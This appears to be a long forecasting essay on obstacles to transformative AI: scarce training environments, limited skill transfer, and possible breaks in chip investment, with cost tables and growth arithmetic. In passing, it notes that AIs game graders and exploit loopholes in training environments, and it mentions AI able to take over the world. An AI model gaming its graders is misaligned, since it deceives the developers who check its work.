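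Adding shops would help only up to a point. The 25 years consist of 100 three-month rounds, and after each round the AI uses what it has learned to make better plans. A million shops could complete every trial in three months, but then the AI would have no chance to try out what it had learned. Cotra told Filan that an AI that needs 100 million examples can often take them in 1,000 rounds of 100,000. At three months each, those rounds would take 250 years, however many shops took part.

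There are several ways to shorten the wait:

| Approach | Trials | Length of a round | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials, 10,000 at once | 1,000,000 | 3 months | 100 | 25 years |
| Simulation 100 times faster than real life, 10,000 at once | 1,000,000 | 22 hours | 100 | 3 months |
| Grading by an early sign of success, 10,000 at once | 1,000,000 | 1 week | 100 | 23 months |
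| Practice on other tasks first, then 100 real trials at once | 1,000 | 3 months | 10 | 2.5 years |

The last row assumes that earlier practice cuts the number of real trials a thousandfold. Cotra suggested a reduction of this size to Narayanan, speculating that after ten million attempts at video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's or engineer's work instead of ten million. An AI that learned more from each trial would also need fewer real trials, even without practicing on games.

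Each shortcut can fail. A simulation is useful only if its customers behave like real ones. Sales after one week are a poor guide if the AI has raised them by selling at a loss. Practice on other tasks may not help the AI run a shop.

Karnofsky describes another shortcut: splitting a long task into short ones. An AI that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step, without anyone grading a million essays. Similarly, the AI could separately practise the many small decisions a shop's managers make, such as how much milk to order. But this works only if good small decisions add up to a good overall plan.

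### The original dispute

Bio Anchors, Cotra's report, put the arrival of transformative AI at the date when a developer could afford the computation to train it. Its section on data and environments said that a fully precise forecast would give somewhat lower probabilities, because the data and environments might not be ready in time. Cotra didn't estimate how much lower.

Karnofsky was more emphatic in his summary of the report, warning that giving an AI a huge number of tries at the key task might be "prohibitively difficult". His follow-up, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, added that 15 years might not be enough to assemble the right environments, and that some tasks might not be learnable even with a great deal of trial and error. He still kept his estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, because developers would have decades to solve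 the problem and strong incentives to do so. He also doubted that anyone would build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks. He thought companies were more likely to put narrow AIs to work across the economy and use the resulting data to train broader ones.

Kokotajlo thought the warning greatly overstated the problem. He argued that a company spending $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and collect data. He also argued that AI needs to learn only one transformative task, such as AI research, so a lack of environments is a lasting obstacle only if it affects every such task. He added that people become generally intelligent from ordinary experience, which shows that learning doesn't always require huge amounts of special data. He estimated that about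 half of Cotra's 10% reserve already covered the possibility that environments would be a severe bottleneck.

A reader who had worked on tests for language models disagreed. The reader argued that most of the datasets we know about were easy to make, so we can learn little from them about datasets that are hard to make. In the reader's view, developers of language models were lucky that people had already written an enormous amount of text for other reasons. The reader added that neural networks start without the preparation that evolution gave the human brain for learning from ordinary experience.

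Karnofsky agreed with the reader on most of these points and considered this a stronger objection to Bio Anchors than Yudkowsky's. He also doubted that AI could transform the world by automating just one task. If automating any one of several tasks were enough, he reasoned, such transformations should have been more common in history. But he kept roughly the same forecast, because he expected developers to focus on training environments once computation was plentiful.

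### Simulating a world for evolution

A critic raised a related objection to the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP, which counts the activity of animals' nervous systems but not the world the animals lived in. If an AI has to evolve in a simulated world, simulating that world might take far more computation than simulating the brains.

Kokotajlo checked this with a rough calculation. Spread over evolutionary history, the anchor allows about 10²⁵ FLOP for each simulated second, so using another 4 × 10²⁴ on the surroundings would hardly change the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, which gives each square metre roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. A plot ten metres on each side would have about as much computing power as a high-end graphics card, which seems enough for fairly detailed physics. But if each of the 10²¹ tiny worms alive at any time needed its own detailed surroundings,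 the simulation would take about ten million times as much computation as the anchor allows.

Critics replied that objects would have to move between plots, and that the compute needed for simulations might not fall as quickly as training algorithms improve. The dispute matters mainly to people who treat the evolution anchor as an upper limit on how long transformative AI could take. It hardly affects Cotra's median, because she gave this anchor little weight. For her other anchors, she expected AI to learn mostly from text, code, images or games, which take little compute to run. In practice, companies have trained AI on tasks much more like these than like a simulated planet.

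### What AI companies buy

When this dispute took place, reinforcement learning mostly meant games. By 2026 a whole industry was building exercises for AI, at prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees and sources put at roughly these levels:

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
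| Supplier's contract with an AI company | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

One copy of a piece of software can host hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often contains only one task. An AI company pays four or five times as much for exclusive access.

Suppliers of training environments include start-ups and older data companies. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that Mechanize, a start-up that builds programming environments, offered engineers up to $500,000 a year, and that Surge, a data company with $1.2 billion in revenue the year before, had set up a new division to build RL environments. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AI companies outsource much of the work of copying websites because it is slow, routine engineering. They also build environments themselves, which keeps their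 training priorities secret, and work with software companies that know their own products best.

Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. But Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Assuming a starting point of $30 million, that growth would bring spending to between $90 million and $150 million, about a tenth of the amount discussed. Wing VC has a stake in this market, since it helped fund an environment company that raised $40 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* puts spending by China's six largest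 AI developers with American data companies at about $500 million a year, but this covers all kinds of data work.

Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the cost of chips. OpenAI is forecast to spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026, so $1 billion would be about a twentieth of that. Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, notes that $1 billion could buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Companies also have reason to pay for quality. Mechanize estimates that they spend about $2,400 on computation to train on each task, and a badly built task wastes that money. Greenblatt agrees with the general argument but thinks Mechanize overestimates, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, how much companies will soon spend on the average environment.

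Kokotajlo was right that companies could pay for environments on a large scale. Keeping the quality high has been harder. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was not. Suppliers have to make sure contractors don't hand the job to a language model, and it can take many rounds of testing to stop an AI from gaming a grader. One researcher complained that many website copies were too buggy to be useful.

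The market also provides little evidence about the hardest cases. Suppliers started with mathematics and programming, then moved into office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A founder explained that AI companies look for tasks that are both valuable and easy to quantify. The market's growth shows that many such tasks exist, but it does not show that developers could build an environment for negotiating a peace treaty.

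Greenblatt thinks better environments already accounted for a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements should mostly keep the trend going, rather than cause the sudden jump in ability that some people expected once companies replaced their crude early environments with good ones. But this also means that the trend depends on a steady supply of new and better environments. If suppliers ran out of tasks they could grade, progress could slow even while companies kept buying chips.

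### Whether AI can build its own environments

AI could make the supply problem much smaller by building environments itself. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that it would struggle without much human help. He guessed that a good new class of environments takes engineers a few days to create, so an AI would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at an 80% success rate. He expected AI to reach that horizon in about three years.

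Progress has been faster than that. The 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026, three doublings short of 24 hours. At four months per doubling, it would reach 24 hours in spring 2027, more than a year ahead of Greenblatt's guess. However, time horizons are measured mostly on tasks that are scored automatically, and environments are hard to score that way. An environment that looks excellent may contain a loophole that nobody notices until an AI exploits it.

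Greenblatt expected AI to help gradually, long before it could do the whole job. One commenter on his essay thought developers could already automate much of the collecting of online tools for AI to practise with, though with limited benefits. Another suggested that Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive worlds, might produce video-game environments for much less than the cost of an hour of developer time. Greenblatt replied that this would not matter for software engineering, the ability that concerned him most.

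Reed doubts that automation would solve the underlying problem. An AI that doesn't understand a task can't reliably tell whether another AI has done it well, so it can't write a good grader. This is a serious difficulty for tasks such as winning an election, but a developer can avoid it for others by hiding the result of a completed experiment and asking the AI to predict it. The developer can then check the prediction against the actual result, even if nobody understands why the experiment came out as it did.

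### Whether practice carries over to messier work

Developers don't need an environment for every task if practice on easy tasks teaches general skills. Cotra and Narayanan disagreed mainly about whether it does. Narayanan argued that AI would have to learn many jobs inside real organisations, which would limit the speed of progress. Cotra thought AI might learn most of what it needs from games, code and AI companies' own internal work, and then need only a little practice on the real job.

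Narayanan and Cotra largely agreed on what would count as evidence. Narayanan said he would find it most convincing if developers working mostly in the laboratory produced a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also have changed his mind substantially if a general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights had worked well by 2025 or 2026. Cotra pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a skill has carried over from other tasks, because AI companies don't publish what their AIs trained on.

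Reed thinks skills mostly don't carry over from one task to another, and that AI will therefore stay much better at some tasks than others. Mechanize says each of its environments takes one engineer about a week to build and is meant to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Reed argues that companies wouldn't have to fix weaknesses one at a time if practice made AI better at everything. Reed also distinguishes text about a task from a record of someone doing it. Programmers leave their actual work online, but nobody publishes the thousands of small steps that go into raising money for a company. Language models can therefore write persuasive advice about the board game *Dominion* without playing it well.

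Learning more from each example would not always help either, because some tasks have no examples. A company finds out whether people want a new product only by offering it to them. Reed thinks no simulator can supply that information in advance.

The argument about Mechanize proves less than it seems to, because companies' purchases of many different environments show that transfer is incomplete, but not that it is absent. Companies would buy many different environments even if each one improved AI a little at everything, since variety is part of what makes a skill general. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees reported that mathematics tasks were easy to make but carried over to other abilities less well, which suggests that the amount of transfer depends on the task.

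Narayanan told Cotra that he tested each new model by playing rock-paper-scissors with it. He let the model move first, so he won every time. When he asked why he was so good at the game, a model might answer that he could read robot minds. It had not learned that players normally move at the same time but take turns in a chat. OpenAI's o3-mini did a little better. Its answer included the fact that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but was still confused about the turns. Narayanan doubted that better reasoning could make up for a poor grasp of context, though he said experiments could change his mind. He was testing models from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

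Even when an AI has the right skills, small error rates add up in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes only 54% of jobs without a mistake. Cotra responds that an AI doesn't need to get each step right the first time if it notices and corrects its own errors.

### One occupation or the whole economy

AI research is one of the easiest kinds of research for an AI to practise, because many experiments finish within hours or days, the results are numbers, and AI companies already have the equipment and expert staff. A lack of training environments is therefore unlikely to delay the automation of AI research, which is the first stage of most timeline models. Reed accepts that companies may achieve this, and disputes only that an AI superhuman at everything else would soon follow.

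Transformative AI requires more than that, since it has to double the overall rate of scientific and technological progress. In biology and medicine, researchers often wait weeks for cells to grow or years for patients to recover, and an AI can't practise by running a million clinical trials. But it may not have to master every part of the work. If AI makes 60% of a research project almost instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the project finishes about 2.5 times as fast. If AI speeds up only 40% of the work, the speedup is less than 1.7-fold, although laboratories could still double their output by running more projects at once.

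Many jobs could stay largely human for years after AI has doubled the pace of science. Diplomats, surgeons and chief executives, for example, do work in which trials are slow or mistakes do serious harm, and other people's reactions are hard to simulate. These jobs matter more if the AI must also be capable of taking over the world, as in Ord's definition. That would require outwitting governments and armies, the kind of skill for which Reed thinks no adequate practice exists.

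Real-world practice need not take decades, however. Once a million businesses use an AI, they can produce a million three-month trials every quarter, if they agree to share the results. The number of rounds then limits how fast the AI learns. There are 76 quarters between the end of 2026 and the end of 2045, so a task with three-month feedback would cause a delay beyond 2045 only if the AI needed more than 76 rounds to learn it and no shortcut worked. A human manager sees 160 quarterly results in a 40-year career and usually becomes competent long before it ends. An AI that needed more rounds than a manager does, with a million trials in each, would be a far less efficient learner.

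Tasks with slower feedback are a greater concern. If each result took five years, AI could complete only three rounds of feedback by 2045. People face the same limit but manage by relying on theory, early signs and experience with similar problems. AI could presumably do the same if it learned as efficiently as people do.

A lack of environments could therefore delay transformative AI by decades mainly if AI also remained unable to learn from few examples, one of the missing methods already discussed. The two obstacles should not count as separate risks of equal size. Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance that some essential task can't be learned through simulation or transfer, and a 20% chance that, in that case, real-world practice would take until after 2045. The chance of a long delay is then 5%. If four fifths of that comes from scenarios in which AI still learns inefficiently, and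 the forecaster has already counted those under missing methods, environments add only one percentage point. Anyone who, like Lifland, has already moved a forecast later because of a possible shortage of training data should check whether that adjustment already includes this risk.

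## Economic and historical data on disrupted investment

Developers need money as well as ideas and practice tasks. Most of the estimates so far assume that companies will keep buying more chips every year. But the money comes from investors, lenders and a handful of very profitable technology companies, and they could stop paying before AI becomes transformative.

AI spending could slow gradually or stop suddenly. In a gradual slowdown, spending keeps rising, but more slowly each year, because larger projects take longer to build or because investors want to see profits before they fund more. In a sudden stop, the world's stock of AI chips stops growing within a year or two. The cause could be a stock market crash, a law or voluntary agreement that halts development, or a war over Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

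Timeline models often already include some gradual slowdown. The AI Futures Model, for example, projects slower growth in computing power and staff. A forecaster who adds a further allowance for gradual slowdown may therefore be counting it twice. Models rarely include a sudden break in growth, so adding an allowance for one usually doesn't double-count.

### Who is paying in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of it went on data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. With Oracle and four Chinese companies included, the total is $957 billion, according to figures from the analyst firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.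 TrendForce expects the nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027. Even in this bullish forecast, spending growth slows from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027.

Much of the money goes to the chip designer Nvidia, which reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice the $57.0 billion of a year before. Its commitments to buy from its own suppliers also rose, from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

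The two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are in very different financial positions. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The 2027 figure assumes that revenue triples, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). To earn $105 billion in 2027 while growing at a constant percentage rate, OpenAI would need to raise its annualised revenue to roughly $190 billion by the end of that year. Anthropic, by contrast, had an operating loss of $567 million last quarter, against OpenAI's $13.5 billion, and raised more than $100 billion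 when it listed its shares in November.

Some of this money would keep flowing if the AI industry merely stopped growing, and some would not:

| Money | Amount | Does it depend on continued growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Partly, since their other businesses are profitable |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | $390 billion | Yes, they exceed three quarters of record sales |
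| OpenAI's computing commitments through 2030 | $750 billion | Yes, they are about 21 times its 2026 revenue |
| OpenAI's cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | Yes, new investors or lenders must cover it |
| Anthropic's operating loss, last quarter | $0.6 billion | Hardly, given the cash it has just raised |

The figure for OpenAI's commitments comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, the commitments would cost about $190 billion a year. OpenAI is still struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, and borrowing is expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), the annualised revenue the company reported in October was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier.

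### Signs of strain

AI shares have already crashed in China. Sterling (2026) writes in *Bubble or Boom?* that the technology-heavy STAR 50 index fell about 40% between its mid-year peak and late October, wiping out roughly $480 billion. The large American companies barely changed their spending plans in those weeks, so a crash in share prices doesn't necessarily stop construction, at least at first.

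The price of renting chips is a more direct measure of demand, but the reports conflict. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in November 2026, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* adds that start-ups may have committed to more than they can use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, reports that Anthropic is handing chips back and SpaceX is cutting its rents. But price indices rose, according to Сизов (2026) in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. One index of the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 chip went from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, and another went from $5.52 to $6.62. The indices probably deserve more weight than brokers' accounts of individual deals because they cover many transactions, though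 neither kind of evidence shows that a break has begun.

### Erdil's argument from revenue

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued from economic trends that AI would probably need about 20 years to automate all remote work. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought forecasters had been extrapolating a vague sense of how impressive AI was. He preferred revenue, since companies pay for AI only if it does something useful. (The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also uses revenue, but to date an Automated Coder, a much earlier milestone.)

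Erdil first estimated the revenue that would correspond to automating all remote work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

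He then extrapolated Nvidia's revenue, which covers data-centre chip sales to AI companies and all other buyers. Its annualized revenue in early 2025 was about $160 billion, which would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion. At the past growth rate, that would take seven or eight years.

Erdil didn't expect that rate to last. Since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter, which is a straight line, not an exponential curve. Extending the line gives a wait of centuries, which he considered far too long. His central forecast was a compromise in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. A rough version, in which the first doubling takes a year, shows how much this changes:

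| Change in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| Falls by 30% | 26 years |
| Falls by 50%, as on a straight line | 127 years |

In the middle row, the seventh doubling takes eight and a half years. The $20 trillion threshold therefore matters much more than it does under steady growth, where halving it shortens the wait by only one year. The threshold is also uncertain, because competition could push the price of AI labour far below the wages it replaces. In that case, AI might automate remote work without ever earning $20 trillion.

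Erdil's main historical evidence for a slowdown was the dotcom boom. By his figures, the combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the crash, the growth rate fell tenfold, and inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000. If Nvidia's growth slowed by as much today, it would take more than 50 years to reach $20 trillion.

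A second calculation also gave an estimate of about 20 years. Erdil expected that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the human brains it replaced. All the brains in the world perform perhaps 10²⁵ operations a second, while all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹. After 20 more years of falling chip prices, spending $10 trillion a year would buy enough chips to perform 10²⁶ operations a second.

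He still gave full automation of remote work about a 30% chance within ten years, because that is what current growth implies if nothing slows it. He gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in that decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast while the stock of chips hardly grew. He thought this was unlikely because researchers do many messy things besides coding and need large experiments to discover better algorithms.

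### Nineteen months later

Nvidia's growth has not slowed in the way Erdil expected. In the year to October 2026, its annualised revenue rose from $228 billion to $463 billion, or by about $59 billion a quarter instead of $20 billion. Doubling in a year is roughly what the naive extrapolation required. If revenue kept growing at this rate, it would pass $20 trillion in early 2032, at the early end of the original estimate of seven to eight years.

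Erdil's method still gives a long wait if the slowdown starts now. About 5.4 doublings remain. If the first takes a year and the growth rate then falls by 30% with each doubling, all 5.4 would take about 14 years, ending around 2040.

But Nvidia's revenue is what companies spend on chips, which can exceed what they earn from AI. OpenAI, for instance, pays for some of its computing with investors' money. Chip sales can therefore grow fast during a bubble, and the dotcom comparison could still prove right, since internet revenue also seemed sure to keep growing in 1999.

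Erdil himself now expects faster progress. In March 2025, his median for economic growth above 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, was about 35 years away (Grilo, 2025, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*). The April essay gave 20 years for automating remote work, or about 2045. In November 2026, his median for "full automation" was 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). These are three different milestones, so the dates are not updates to a single forecast. But full automation should be at least as hard as automating remote work, so his date for remote work has probably moved earlier by five years or more.

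Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, also gives about a 20% chance that AI outperforms every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil told Patel that he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips.

### If compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in spending would delay AI. Its argument starts from two trends between 2019 and 2025: time horizons doubled every seven months, and the compute used for research and development grew at a steady rate.

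They assume that time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute too. If experiments are the only input, the efficiency of algorithms eventually grows at a fixed fraction of the rate at which experimental compute grows. More compute then helps twice, through larger training runs and through better algorithms. Because both trends were steady, the two growth rates must be proportional:

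future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth fell to half its past rate, time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

To apply the formula, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. They found these delays:

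| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown starts.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose at a similar rate in both families, growing a little under threefold for each tenfold increase in training compute. The benefit seemed to shrink at larger scales, and allowing for this extended the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. But the evidence is thin because it comes from only two model families and 30 data points.

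The study's dates are outdated, since AI can now do tasks that take a person about a week. The acceleration at Anthropic is also some evidence against the proportionality assumption, because training compute doesn't explain it. But the formula also includes compute for experiments, which may have grown faster than training compute, so the assumption may still be right even though the old trend has not continued.

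A larger reservation is that the main model leaves out labour, and so assumes that AI can't speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers in an appendix, but the result changes little. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

We can also use the appendix's estimates for OpenAI to calculate how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing entirely. OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, and a 1% increase in researchers eventually makes algorithms about 0.64% more efficient. If staff kept growing at that rate, algorithms would improve about 1.35-fold a year (1.6^0.64), compared with threefold in recent years.

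Automated researchers could raise this figure, but on the same numbers their gains would not sustain themselves. If a 10% gain in efficiency let a company run 10% more AI researchers on the same chips, their extra work would make algorithms about 6% more efficient. The next round would add about 4%, and later gains would shrink towards zero. Each round would match the one before only if a 10% gain in efficiency added the equivalent of 16% more research labour, which is possible if the AIs also become better researchers. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to settle the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

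### Larger projects take longer

A slowdown could also happen with no loss of confidence at all. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time, the wait between planning a new AI and releasing it:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
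| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times slow growth because investors rarely risk everything at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, wait to see what it earns, and then consider the next. Each wait is longer than the last, so the delays accumulate. OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date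 to about 2035.

Epoch AI acknowledges that companies might shorten the wait. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money. The lead time might grow by only four months with each tenfold increase. Companies can also keep training runs growing for a year or two after growth in their total compute slows, by using a larger share of it for training.

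The spending figures for 2026 don't yet show the predicted slowdown. If Amazon's capital spending grew 60% a year from this year's $220 billion, it would total more than $1.1 trillion from 2026 to 2028. That isn't a trillion-dollar cluster, since Amazon also builds warehouses and serves many customers, but sums of this size have quickly become normal. But delays are appearing. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, and Sterling describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity.

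Even if Epoch AI is right, lead times would postpone the largest clusters by about five years. A delay of decades needs something worse.

### What happened in earlier AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed twice. In the early 1970s the field depended on a few government agencies for money. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised, and Britain cut its support. The American military's research agency, under pressure to fund only work with a clear military use, also cut back. Funding recovered around 1980, when companies began to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Japan launched a large national project in 1982, and Britain and the United States soon started their own in response.

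That boom ended in 1987. Many expert systems ran on special computers built for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, and the market for these machines collapsed once ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. American government funding fell again soon afterwards. This second winter has no agreed end. Business interest in machine learning had recovered by the late 1990s, but neural networks attracted heavy investment only after 2012. The first collapse lasted about six years and the second between about ten and 25, depending on what counts as a recovery.

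Research continued during both AI winters, and many of the ideas behind the later boom came from years when AI was unfashionable. Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis described how to train neural networks by backpropagation, the method used for nearly all of them today. In the 1990s Yann LeCun and colleagues built networks that read handwritten cheques, and the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, dates from 1997.

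Computers kept getting cheaper while AI funding was low, because banks, offices and eventually households were buying them. When money for AI returned, researchers had far more computing power than before without having paid for its development. That might not happen again, because data centres now account for 93% of Nvidia's revenue. If AI companies stopped buying, chip makers would lose the customers who pay for each new generation of AI chips, and progress in hardware could slow as well.

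In other ways AI is much less fragile now. A handful of officials could end most AI research in 1974, but no single funder can do that today. AI also earns money, so a company in Anthropic's position could lose all its outside investors and still pay for research at roughly its present scale, as long as its customers stayed. In both earlier collapses, funding fell after disappointing results from methods that didn't work well. A crash today would hit a technology that works, which makes the dotcom crash a better comparison. The internet kept spreading after 2000, though its revenue never grew at the old rate again.

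Three cases are too few to give a reliable estimate of how long the next break in investment would last. AI funding has never stayed low for two decades, unless the second AI winter lasted until 2012.

### Closing a thousandfold gap

How much a break matters depends on how far AI still has to go. Suppose transformative AI requires 1,000 times more effective compute than developers have now. The time needed is

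years = log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly growth)

At 10.7-fold a year, the average since 2020, that would take about three years. If compute stops growing while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, it would take about six. If total growth falls to 1.3-fold a year, it would take 26. Growth of 1.3-fold could come from slow algorithmic progress on a fixed stock of chips, as in the calculation with frozen compute, or from a steady budget that buys slightly cheaper chips each year, with no algorithmic progress.

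The thousandfold gap is only an illustration. Kwa's model implies that in January 2026 developers were more than a million-fold short of automating 99% of AI research, and that a year of growth would have cut this gap to around 100,000-fold.

| Remaining gap | 10.7-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2 years | 4 years | 18 years |
| 1,000-fold | 3 years | 6 years | 26 years |
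| 100,000-fold | 5 years | 10 years | 44 years |

Every date in the middle column is before 2045. A permanent end to growth in compute would therefore delay transformative AI by years rather than decades, as long as algorithms kept improving at the same pace. But algorithmic progress seems to have depended on growing compute, so the middle column probably understates the delay from a long freeze. On the other hand, automated research could keep algorithms improving faster than people alone would.

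A break also has to last a long time to cause a delay of decades. Suppose growth drops to 1.3-fold a year for six years, about the length of the first AI winter, and then returns to 10.7-fold. The thousandfold gap would close after about eight years instead of three. To push the date beyond 2045, slow growth would have to continue for 18 of the next 19 years. A weak recovery, like the one after the dotcom crash, could have the same effect, but only if growth stayed below about 1.5-fold a year for another thirteen years after the six slow ones.

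### War and legal halts

A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would severely disrupt the supply of AI chips, but the chips already installed elsewhere would remain. A replacement factory takes four to five years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures. If no new AI chips arrived for five years but algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, they would end up 243 times as efficient. That would leave a factor of about four of the thousandfold gap, and the war would delay transformative AI by less than three years. With total growth of 1.3-fold a year, the delay would be a little over four years. Rebuilding could take much longer if the war also cut off specialised equipment or trained staff.

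The same arithmetic applies to a halt by law or agreement. A five-year ban on buying AI chips would cause about as long a delay as the war. A ban that covered only large training runs might cause a shorter delay, because companies could keep buying chips and running smaller experiments, then train at a much larger scale as soon as the ban ended.

If chip purchases halt in one country, the chips may simply go to buyers elsewhere. In autumn 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Investment bank researchers thought this could cut Nvidia's sales by as much as $66 billion the following year, according to Сизов. Nvidia no longer counts on any revenue from data-centre computing in China. But the head of one computing company estimated that the restrictions might free about a gigawatt of capacity for other customers, and Parekh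 expects American developers to benefit. The rule slows compute growth for Chinese developers but does little to slow the companies closest to transformative AI.

A halt that lasted until 2045 would have to bind at least the United States and China through several changes of government, while the cost of breaking it kept falling. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues leaves out deliberate slowdowns, so anyone using it has to add the chance of such a treaty.

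### What a delay of decades would require

A thousandfold gap would stay open until the end of 2045 only if effective compute grew by less than about 44% a year on average, starting now. That would require both that spending on chips stop growing for most of two decades and that algorithmic progress slow to a small fraction of its present rate. If algorithms stopped improving tomorrow but compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the gap would still close in about five and a half years.

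If an aggressive timeline model is right, there is little time for a severe break in investment before transformative AI arrives. Suppose such a break has a 10% chance of starting in any year, and one break in ten holds growth below the threshold until 2045. The chance of a break within the next three years is then 27%, and the chance of a long delay is about 3%. If the model is wrong and transformative AI would have taken ten years even without a break, the chance of a break rises to 65% and the chance of a long delay to between 6% and 7%. Both inputs are guesses, and the one-in-ten figure is especially hard to defend because no collapse in AI funding has clearly lasted that long.

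The forecast may also include part of this risk already. A break can last until 2045 only if algorithms nearly stop improving too, and a forecaster who has assigned some probability to a missing method has probably counted some of those cases.
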